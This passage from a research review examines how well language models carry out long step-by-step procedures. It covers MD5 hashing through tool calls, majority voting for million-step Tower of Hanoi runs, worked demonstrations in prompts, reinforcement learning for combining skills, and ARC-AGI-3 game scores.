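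The longest procedures are a flawed test of whether a model stays correct over many steps, because the numbers also get larger as steps are added. Some products exceeded 10^190. With decimal inputs, the reference program uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which keeps only about 16 significant digits, so it could mark an exact product as wrong. The addition and subtraction results are better evidence about the effect of length.

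Mannem and colleagues avoided long texts. They split the shortest solutions of four puzzles into single moves and trained two small models, T5-small and GPT-2, to predict the next position from the current position and the goal. At test time, a program fed each predicted position back to the model until it reached the goal or made an illegal move. They trained the models on puzzles of sizes 1 to 7 and tested them on sizes 8 to 10.

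In Block World, where the player rearranges stacks of blocks, the pretrained T5 solved 97.3% of new puzzles at the training sizes and 81.0% of the larger ones. It scored 84% at eight and nine blocks and 75% at ten. The model succeeded beyond the training sizes, but the larger puzzles took fewer than nine moves on average, compared with about six for the smaller ones, so the test is better evidence about larger positions than about long procedures.

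On the Tower of Hanoi, T5 scored zero at sizes 8 to 10. Mannem and colleagues attribute this partly to the number of moves, which roughly doubles with each disk. But T5 also failed with two disks, where three moves are enough, so length can't have been the main cause. T5 had few puzzles to learn from. There were only 42 at the training sizes, compared with 549 in Block World, and the researchers held some of the 42 back for testing. The written state may also have been a problem, because it gave the position of every disk but not which one had moved last. Without that information, the model could not use the simple alternating rule and had to work out the right move from the whole position.

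### An MD5 hash in 196 calls

In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) chose MD5, a procedure that offers no shortcuts. MD5 turns a text into a hash, or fingerprint, by repeatedly mixing four numbers of up to ten digits each. A single wrong digit ruins the result. A short text takes 64 rounds. In each round, the model calls a program three times, to get the round's constants, an intermediate value and the mixed result. With two more calls at the start and two at the end, the total is 196 calls.

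The program does all the arithmetic, as in the tutor method, but it does not keep track of the model's place in the procedure. The model has to choose each call and copy the right numbers into it. After every round it must also shift the four numbers a, b, c and d. The old d becomes the new a, the mixed result becomes b, the old b becomes c, and the old c becomes d.

The model was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI that uses about five billion of its parameters for each token. On one company's servers, 21 of the 34 runs that returned a hash were correct, or 62%. That would correspond to about 99.75% accuracy on each of the 196 dependent calls. Another 71 runs on those servers returned no hash, because the model looped or stopped early, or because the researchers aborted the run during development. If all of these count as failures, the success rate is 20%, which corresponds to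 about 99.2% per call. The rate for the best configuration is hard to determine, since the total includes aborted runs and apparently several configurations. Still, the 21 correct hashes show that a model can carry an exact state through all 196 calls, because a hash can't be guessed.

When a run returned a wrong hash, the model had usually made a mistake in the shift after a round, or had skipped or repeated a call. Arithmetic played little part in the failures. In seven long runs the model jumped from round 39 to round 48, which never happened in a successful run. Rounds 40 to 47 are the second half of a block of 16 similar rounds, so the model may have lost track of which round it was on.

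Success also depended on whether the model's earlier reasoning stayed in its context. When the software removed that reasoning after each turn, the model usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls. Pai and Xian then put the same reasoning, word for word, into the visible part of the model's replies, and the model still failed. They conclude that the reasoning has to stay in the channel where the model was trained to write it.

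This seems to contradict Sinha and colleagues, who found that removing earlier turns made models more reliable. But the two tasks keep their state in different places. In the running sum, the last answer contains everything the model needs. In MD5, the results of earlier calls are still visible, but the model must track which ones are now a, b, c and d, and it may have recorded this only in its reasoning. Deleting old text helps by removing mistakes, but it hurts if it also removes the state.

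In another version, Pai and Xian replaced the program with a second copy of the model, which calculated each result three times and returned the majority answer. They report that this removed most arithmetic errors, but do not say how many hashes this version got right. Correcting all the remaining arithmetic errors did not fix a run in which the first model had lost the state.

### How voting lowers the error rate

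Suppose a model gets each step wrong 1% of the time and makes its errors independently. It answers every step three times, and the majority wins. In the worst case all wrong answers are identical, so two of them are enough to win. The chance of at least two errors is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The error rate falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 3,400, and the chance of completing 196 steps rises from 14% to 94%.

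That would still not be enough for a million steps. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, therefore let the model keep answering until one answer has k more votes than any other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, the probability that it wins is

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

Every series of votes that the right answer wins has a mirror image, with right and wrong votes exchanged, that the wrong answer wins. The first series contains k more right votes than wrong ones, so if each vote is right with probability p, it is (p / (1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. At 99% accuracy, the odds that a single vote is right are 99 to 1, and the odds that the right answer wins are 99^k to 1.

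With 20 disks, the Tower of Hanoi takes 1,048,575 moves. If each vote is independent and right 99% of the time, the formula gives these chances of a flawless run:

| Lead required (k) | Wrong decisions | All 196 steps right | All 1,048,575 steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 14% | practically 0% |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 98% | practically 0% |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 99.98% | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | over 99.99% | 99% |

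With a required lead of k = 4 votes, each move takes about 4.1 votes on average, so the whole puzzle would need about 4.3 million answers. The number of answers grows roughly in proportion to k, while the error rate falls by a factor of about 99 each time k goes up by one.

Meyerson and colleagues report that their system MAKER solved the 20-disk puzzle without error, and that fairly small models without special reasoning training were enough. Each call asks for only one move and the resulting position. A program takes both from the winning answer and puts the new position into the next prompt, so no call contains the history of earlier moves. The program also discards answers with warning signs such as a wrong format, because a model that gets the format wrong may also have got the move wrong.

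The independence assumption is the weak point. If the model gives the same wrong move 60% of the time at some position, a vote with k = 3 will choose that move 77% of the time, and a larger k will choose it even more often. For a million-step run to succeed, the right answer must be the most common one at practically every step, which a high average accuracy does not guarantee. DeepSeek-R1's failures when it always wrote the most probable token suggest that some mistakes do recur in this way, at least when a model writes the whole solution in one text.

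Sinha and colleagues had Gemma3-12B answer every turn several times without writing out its reasoning, using about as many tokens as a chain of thought would take. The majority answer was only slightly more reliable than a single answer, and much less reliable than an answer with a chain of thought. Perhaps the model tended to make the same mistake every time because it had to calculate without intermediate steps. All its answers in a turn were also based on the same conversation, including any earlier errors. Voting seems to work best when the step is already easy and the context contains nothing that might mislead the model.

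A vote after each step removes mistakes before the next step can build on them. If the vote were instead between complete solutions to a 1,000-step procedure, it would almost never include a correct one, because with 99% accuracy per step, only about one in 23,000 attempts would be entirely correct.

### Who keeps track

The successful and unsuccessful experiments differ in how much of the procedure the model has to manage:

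| Experiment | What the model does | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi in one text | chooses all the moves, keeps track of the disks and decides when to stop | checks the finished list |
| MD5 with exact tools | chooses every call, carries the four numbers and decides when to stop | calculates the results |
| Tower of Hanoi with one move per call | chooses one move and writes the new position | passes on the position, counts the votes and stops after a fixed number of moves |

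In the million-step run, the model could hardly lose its place or run out of room, because the prompt for move 900,000 looks much like the prompt for move nine. It could still get a step wrong, but voting can reduce that risk. The run is convincing evidence that a system built around a language model can follow a very long procedure, but it tests the model itself on only one short step at a time. As with the tutor, the program handles the part that models do worst.

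MD5 is a better test of whether a model can keep track of its state by itself. Voting on the arithmetic could not correct the remaining cases where the model lost track of the four numbers that make up that state. Pai and Xian suggest giving the model a tool for storing these numbers and reading them back, but they have not tested it. Meyerson and colleagues' approach requires more preparation, because someone must first divide the task into steps so small that the right answer is nearly always the most common one. They assume this has already been done.

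## Who supplies the steps, and do they carry over to new tasks?

In most of the successes so far, a person who already knew the algorithm wrote the steps, as Qian and colleagues did for the tutor. If every new task needs its own demonstration, writing one is a kind of programming, and for addition an ordinary program takes less work and is more reliable. Demonstrations would be much more useful if models could learn more from them than the procedure they show.

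Step-by-step demonstrations would have to carry over to new tasks, because there are too many tasks to demonstrate each one. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) therefore suggests that a model should learn basic skills from simple examples, then learn to combine them from a few examples of the combined task. Its experiments indicate that this works only if the model recognises the combination and matches each skill to the right step.

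### Proofs that go beyond the examples

*Testing the General Deductive Reasoning Capacity of Large Language Models* (Saparov, Pang and colleagues, 2023) tested transfer in GPT-3.5, PaLM, LLaMA and FLAN-T5 using short logical proofs. A simple example is "Alex is a dog. All dogs are mammals. Alex is a mammal." The prompt usually contained eight worked proofs, with invented words such as "wumpus" so that the model could not rely on facts about animals. A program translated each sentence of the model's proof into logic and checked every step.

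The models handled new combinations of rules surprisingly well. When each example used only one rule of logic and the test proof needed two to four different rules, accuracy was usually about the same as with examples that already combined rules. PaLM, LLaMA and FLAN-T5 sometimes did better with the simpler examples. However, GPT-3.5 and PaLM had trouble with proofs that needed four different rules.

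The models could also use some rules that no example showed, such as concluding from "Alex is a cat" that Alex is a cat or orange. But they needed demonstrations of proof by cases, which assumes each alternative in turn, and of proof by contradiction, which assumes a statement and derives something impossible. When GPT-3.5 was told that Max was a tumpus, a rompus or a lempus, it simply asserted that Max was a tumpus. It completed some proofs by contradiction using a shortcut (dogs are mammals, Alex is not a mammal, so Alex is not a dog).

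When the examples were two steps deep, accuracy fell as the test proofs grew to five steps. But in most cases it also fell when the examples were as deep as the test proofs, so the deeper proofs were harder in themselves. Many studies of length lack this comparison, and without it a drop in accuracy can look like a failure to generalise. Saparov and colleagues' results fit Tong and colleagues' theory that examples mainly help a model pick out something it learned in pretraining. These models had apparently not learned to make an assumption and later drop it well enough to do so unprompted.

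### Worked reasoning and the wrong rule

Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, had models turn statements into questions, using examples that fit two rules. One example turns "The yaks near my salamanders have amused your unicorn" into "Have the yaks near my salamanders amused your unicorn?" The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, but moving the first auxiliary verb gives the same result here. The two rules give different results on the test sentences. In "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks", the first auxiliary is "have", but the question must begin with "Haven't".

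Some prompts added worked reasoning that named the main subject and the main verb phrase, which pointed to the correct rule. This tended to raise accuracy on sentences like the examples, but not on sentences where the rules give different answers. Someone who tested only sentences like the examples would have concluded that the demonstrations had worked.

In another task, the model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A model that takes the shortcut of answering yes whenever the second sentence reuses words from the first would wrongly conclude that "the actor slept" follows from "the lawyer near the actor slept". On problems where the right answer was no, worked reasoning lowered the accuracy of eight of the ten models. GPT-4 fell from 64% to 58%, Codex from 81% to 59%, and GPT-3 from 82% to 2%, while CodeLlama, a model trained on program code, improved from 69% to 79%.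 On problems where the right answer was yes, GPT-3 rose from 56% to 99%, so with worked reasoning it answered yes almost every time. The examples came from a different dataset and may have contained little that ruled out the shortcut.

### General and specific advice

*Chain of Thoughtlessness?* varied how widely a demonstrated procedure applies. Its main task was the block-stacking puzzle Blocksworld. In the simplest version, all the blocks start on the table and the goal is a single stack. The examples built stacks of two or three blocks, and the tests went up to 20. The table gives the accuracy on 261 of these simple problems:

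| What the prompt contained | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| the problem alone | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| "let's think step by step" | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| solved stacking problems, without reasoning | 8.8% | 18.0% | 15.7% |
| reasoning that suits any planning problem | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| reasoning that suits any Blocksworld problem | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| reasoning for building one stack from the table | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

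The planning-wide demonstration explained why each action was allowed and what it changed, but not how to choose an action, and it hardly helped. The general Blocksworld procedure is to put every block on the table and then build the required stacks. The paper's scores don't support its conclusion that only the most specific prompt helps much. GPT-4 did almost as well with the general procedure, and Claude 3 Opus did better with it. Accuracy fell sharply for taller stacks whichever prompt the models had, which better supports the paper's pessimism. The general procedure also didn't meaningfully improve accuracy on the full range of Blocksworld problems, where the solver may first have to take stacks apart.

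The paper also argues that the models fail to learn the algorithm, not just to carry it out. In one test, they had to simplify nested sums, products and other operations in which every intermediate result was a single digit. This allows only 118 different calculations, and five models got all of them right when asked one at a time, but GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy still fell on long expressions. However, Liang and colleagues' results suggest that steps become less reliable within longer chains, so perfect scores on isolated steps don't rule out errors in carrying out the algorithm.

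Coin flips were an exception. With the demonstrations Wei and colleagues had used, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed above 90% up to about 30 flips. The state in this task is always heads or tails, whereas in the letter-joining task, where the demonstrations failed at greater lengths, the state grows with every word.

### When demonstrations do harm

All the models in these three studies date from 2024 or before. Newer ones have usually had extensive training in reasoning, so demonstrations may help them less. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, report a case in which demonstrations greatly reduced accuracy. Ministral-3-8B, an open-weight model with about eight billion parameters, solved 87.5% of a set of competition mathematics problems when the prompt only asked it to work step by step. It solved 68.1% when the prompt included three worked solutions to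 randomly chosen problems, and 26.5% when it included three solutions retrieved because their problems resembled the question.

| Demonstrations | Average prompt length | Correct answers | Answers that matched a demonstration instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| three random | 3,859 tokens | 68.1% | 15.1% |
| one retrieved | 3,807 tokens | 68.5% | 14.9% |
| three retrieved | 11,112 tokens | 26.5% | 64.3% |

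The retrieved solutions were long because Zhang and colleagues had left out problems that the model always solved, and harder problems need longer solutions. One retrieved solution was as long as three random ones combined and did as much harm. As the last column shows, when the prompt contained three long solutions, the model often answered one of the demonstrated problems instead of the question, so it seems to have had more trouble locating the right problem than doing the mathematics.

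To separate length from quality, the researchers gave models a reworded version of the test problem together with its solution. One demonstration helped substantially. Repeating it helped a little more at first, but with enough copies, accuracy dropped below its level with no demonstration. Every added token was relevant, so length alone must have caused the decline.

Demonstrations improved accuracy in other cases, so these figures don't mean that they generally harm current models. On the same mathematics problems, the accuracy of Gemma-4-E4B, an open-weight model from Google, rose from 67.7% without demonstrations to 77.9% with random ones and 74.1% with retrieved ones. Much of this improvement may have come from learning how to format the answer, because Gemma scored about 91% without demonstrations when another model extracted its answers from badly formatted output. Random demonstrations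 also raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 31.3% to 46.1% on a task that required finding the name between two given names in a list.

Demonstrations are more clearly useful on tasks that a model has not practised. Hell and Thiele (2026), in *LLMs with in-context learning for Algorithmic Theoretical Physics*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 nine problems about small disturbances of spacetime in modified theories of gravity. Physicists have a general recipe for such calculations, but the details differ from case to case. Eight of the problems came from a recently introduced theory, so they had no published solutions. The model could send commands to Maple, a symbolic algebra program.

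| What the prompt contained | Length | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| ten worked examples | 60,000 tokens | 5 of 9 |
| three representative examples | 18,000 tokens | 5 of 9 |
| three examples, one of them tailored to earlier mistakes | 24,000 tokens | 7 of 9 |
| the recipe in abstract form, without code | 2,000 tokens | 3 of 9 |

With only the recipe, the model did little of the calculation in Maple and restarted the program an average of nine times per problem, compared with about twice when it had examples. The advantage of the tailored prompt is less certain. Hell and Thiele ran each problem only once, and they wrote the new example after seeing the model fail on the same nine problems. They also added hints, such as how to interpret "flat background", which the model had misread in three problems. The prompt might work less well on problems they had not seen.

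In both of the failures that remained with the tailored set, the model varied the geometry of spacetime but not an additional field. The earlier sets of examples had included a case with such a field, and the tailored set had not. On one well-known problem, the model had used a trick from its general knowledge with the earlier prompts, but it followed the demonstrated method when given the tailored example. The model learned the method as shown, including its omissions. Letting the model reason first, which was tested on one problem from each prompt, did not change the results, though it had only 1,024 tokens for this.

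### Learning from rewards

Finished solutions are also a poor way to teach search. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with arithmetic operations to make 24. With 12 ordered pairs of numbers and four operations, there are up to 48 possible first moves. A finished solution shows only the three moves that worked, not the ones the solver tried and dropped. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) found that models given such examples copied their style but often failed to reach 24.

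Reinforcement learning (RL) offers another way to acquire the steps. Fine-tuning on demonstrations makes each token that the demonstrator wrote more probable. In RL, the model writes several attempts of its own, and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less so, in order to increase

expected reward = sum over all attempts of P(attempt | problem) × reward(attempt)

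Nobody has to write the steps, and the model can break a problem down in a way that no person would have chosen. But it can learn only from successes it finds by itself. If it solves a problem 0.01% of the time and makes 16 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.16%. When all the attempts fail, they receive the same reward, so training doesn't favor any of them. Checking only the answer also means that wrong steps aren't penalized. Zhao and colleagues' models would have received the full reward when they carried out two operations in the wrong order and still got the right string.

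Critics suspect that RL only makes a model produce more often what it could already produce. One reason, which *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* mentions, is that RL's advantage shrinks when both the original and the trained model get many attempts. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. If RL then raises its success rate per attempt to 90%, the model is far more useful but has not necessarily learned anything new.

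### Which combinations RL can teach

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether RL can teach a model new skills, using a task in which the model predicts the result of transforming a string. They report that a model that knows the transformations f and g separately can learn through RL to apply one to the result of the other, and they count this ability to combine them as a new skill.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a game like the Game of 24 in which the target and the quantity of numbers can vary. They drew each solution as a tree showing which results feed into which. After RL, models could solve problems with more numbers than in training and use trees of unfamiliar shapes. The models learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c + d) before deeply nested ones. They still struggled with expressions that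 nest to the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)), possibly because a model writing from left to right must write "a −" before it has worked out the rest.

The results in *OMEGA* (2025) were less encouraging. Models practised two mathematical skills separately through RL, often reaching more than 69% accuracy on each, but they almost always failed on problems that required both. Their accuracy stayed near zero in most settings on problems that required a new kind of strategy.

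The results differ partly because the training problems do. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing problems in pairs, so that the answer to one became part of the other. After RL on these pairs, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 69.4% of three-part problems, compared with 40.3% after RL on ordinary problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%. These models had practised passing a result from one problem to the next, which *OMEGA* deliberately left out of training. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, while training on individual skills carried over less well to combined tasks.

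*Select and Improve* (2026) suggests that a model may need to see some combinations of skills before RL begins. It used chains of algebra problems in which each result feeds into the next. RL on chains of three to five parts substantially improved models whose fine-tuning had included worked two-part chains. The same RL brought no improvement to models that had the individual skills but had not seen the two-part examples. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. The difference could arise because RL needs occasional successes. A model that never completes a three-part chain gets no reward to learn from, while two-part chains might be short enough to complete by luck. Neither result proves this explanation, but researchers could test it by measuring how often each model succeeds before RL.

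If this explanation is right, a few demonstrations get the model to its first successes, and RL then makes the skill more reliable and extends it to longer chains. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* similarly argues that imitation often confines a model to the kinds of reasoning it has observed, while RL helps it recombine familiar steps. People must still choose the problems, decide whether to include combinations, and have a reliable way to check the answers.

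### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests models on unfamiliar tasks without supplying any steps. The tasks are interactive games in which a model acts in turns and observes what changes. The model gets no instructions or goal, and has to discover the rules and what counts as winning (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report by the organisation behind the test, says that the scoring should allow a comparison of how efficiently people and models use their actions. The score therefore depends on more than the share of games a model wins.

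People can solve all the games in ARC-AGI-3. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.16%. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the Standard harness. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's actions back to the game, and the Standard one is the same for every developer's model.

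So a current model can often work out what to do in a new game without a demonstration of that game. This counts against the view that people must always supply the steps. It is weaker evidence about distribution shift, because outsiders don't know what GPT-6 Astra trained on. Developers have known the format since March at the latest, and could have trained their models on many similar games. A new game might then be unfamiliar in its details but in-distribution as a kind of problem. We also can't tell from the scores how much of the rise came from RL, since the models differ in many other ways.

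As in the MD5 experiment, success also depended heavily on how the harness handled the record of earlier steps. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the context, the text available to the model as it plays. The games also make some mistakes easier to correct than they would be in a long calculation. A player who guesses a rule wrongly can see when an action doesn't have the expected effect and try something else, but a model that drops a carry in the twentieth column of a sum gets no such signal.
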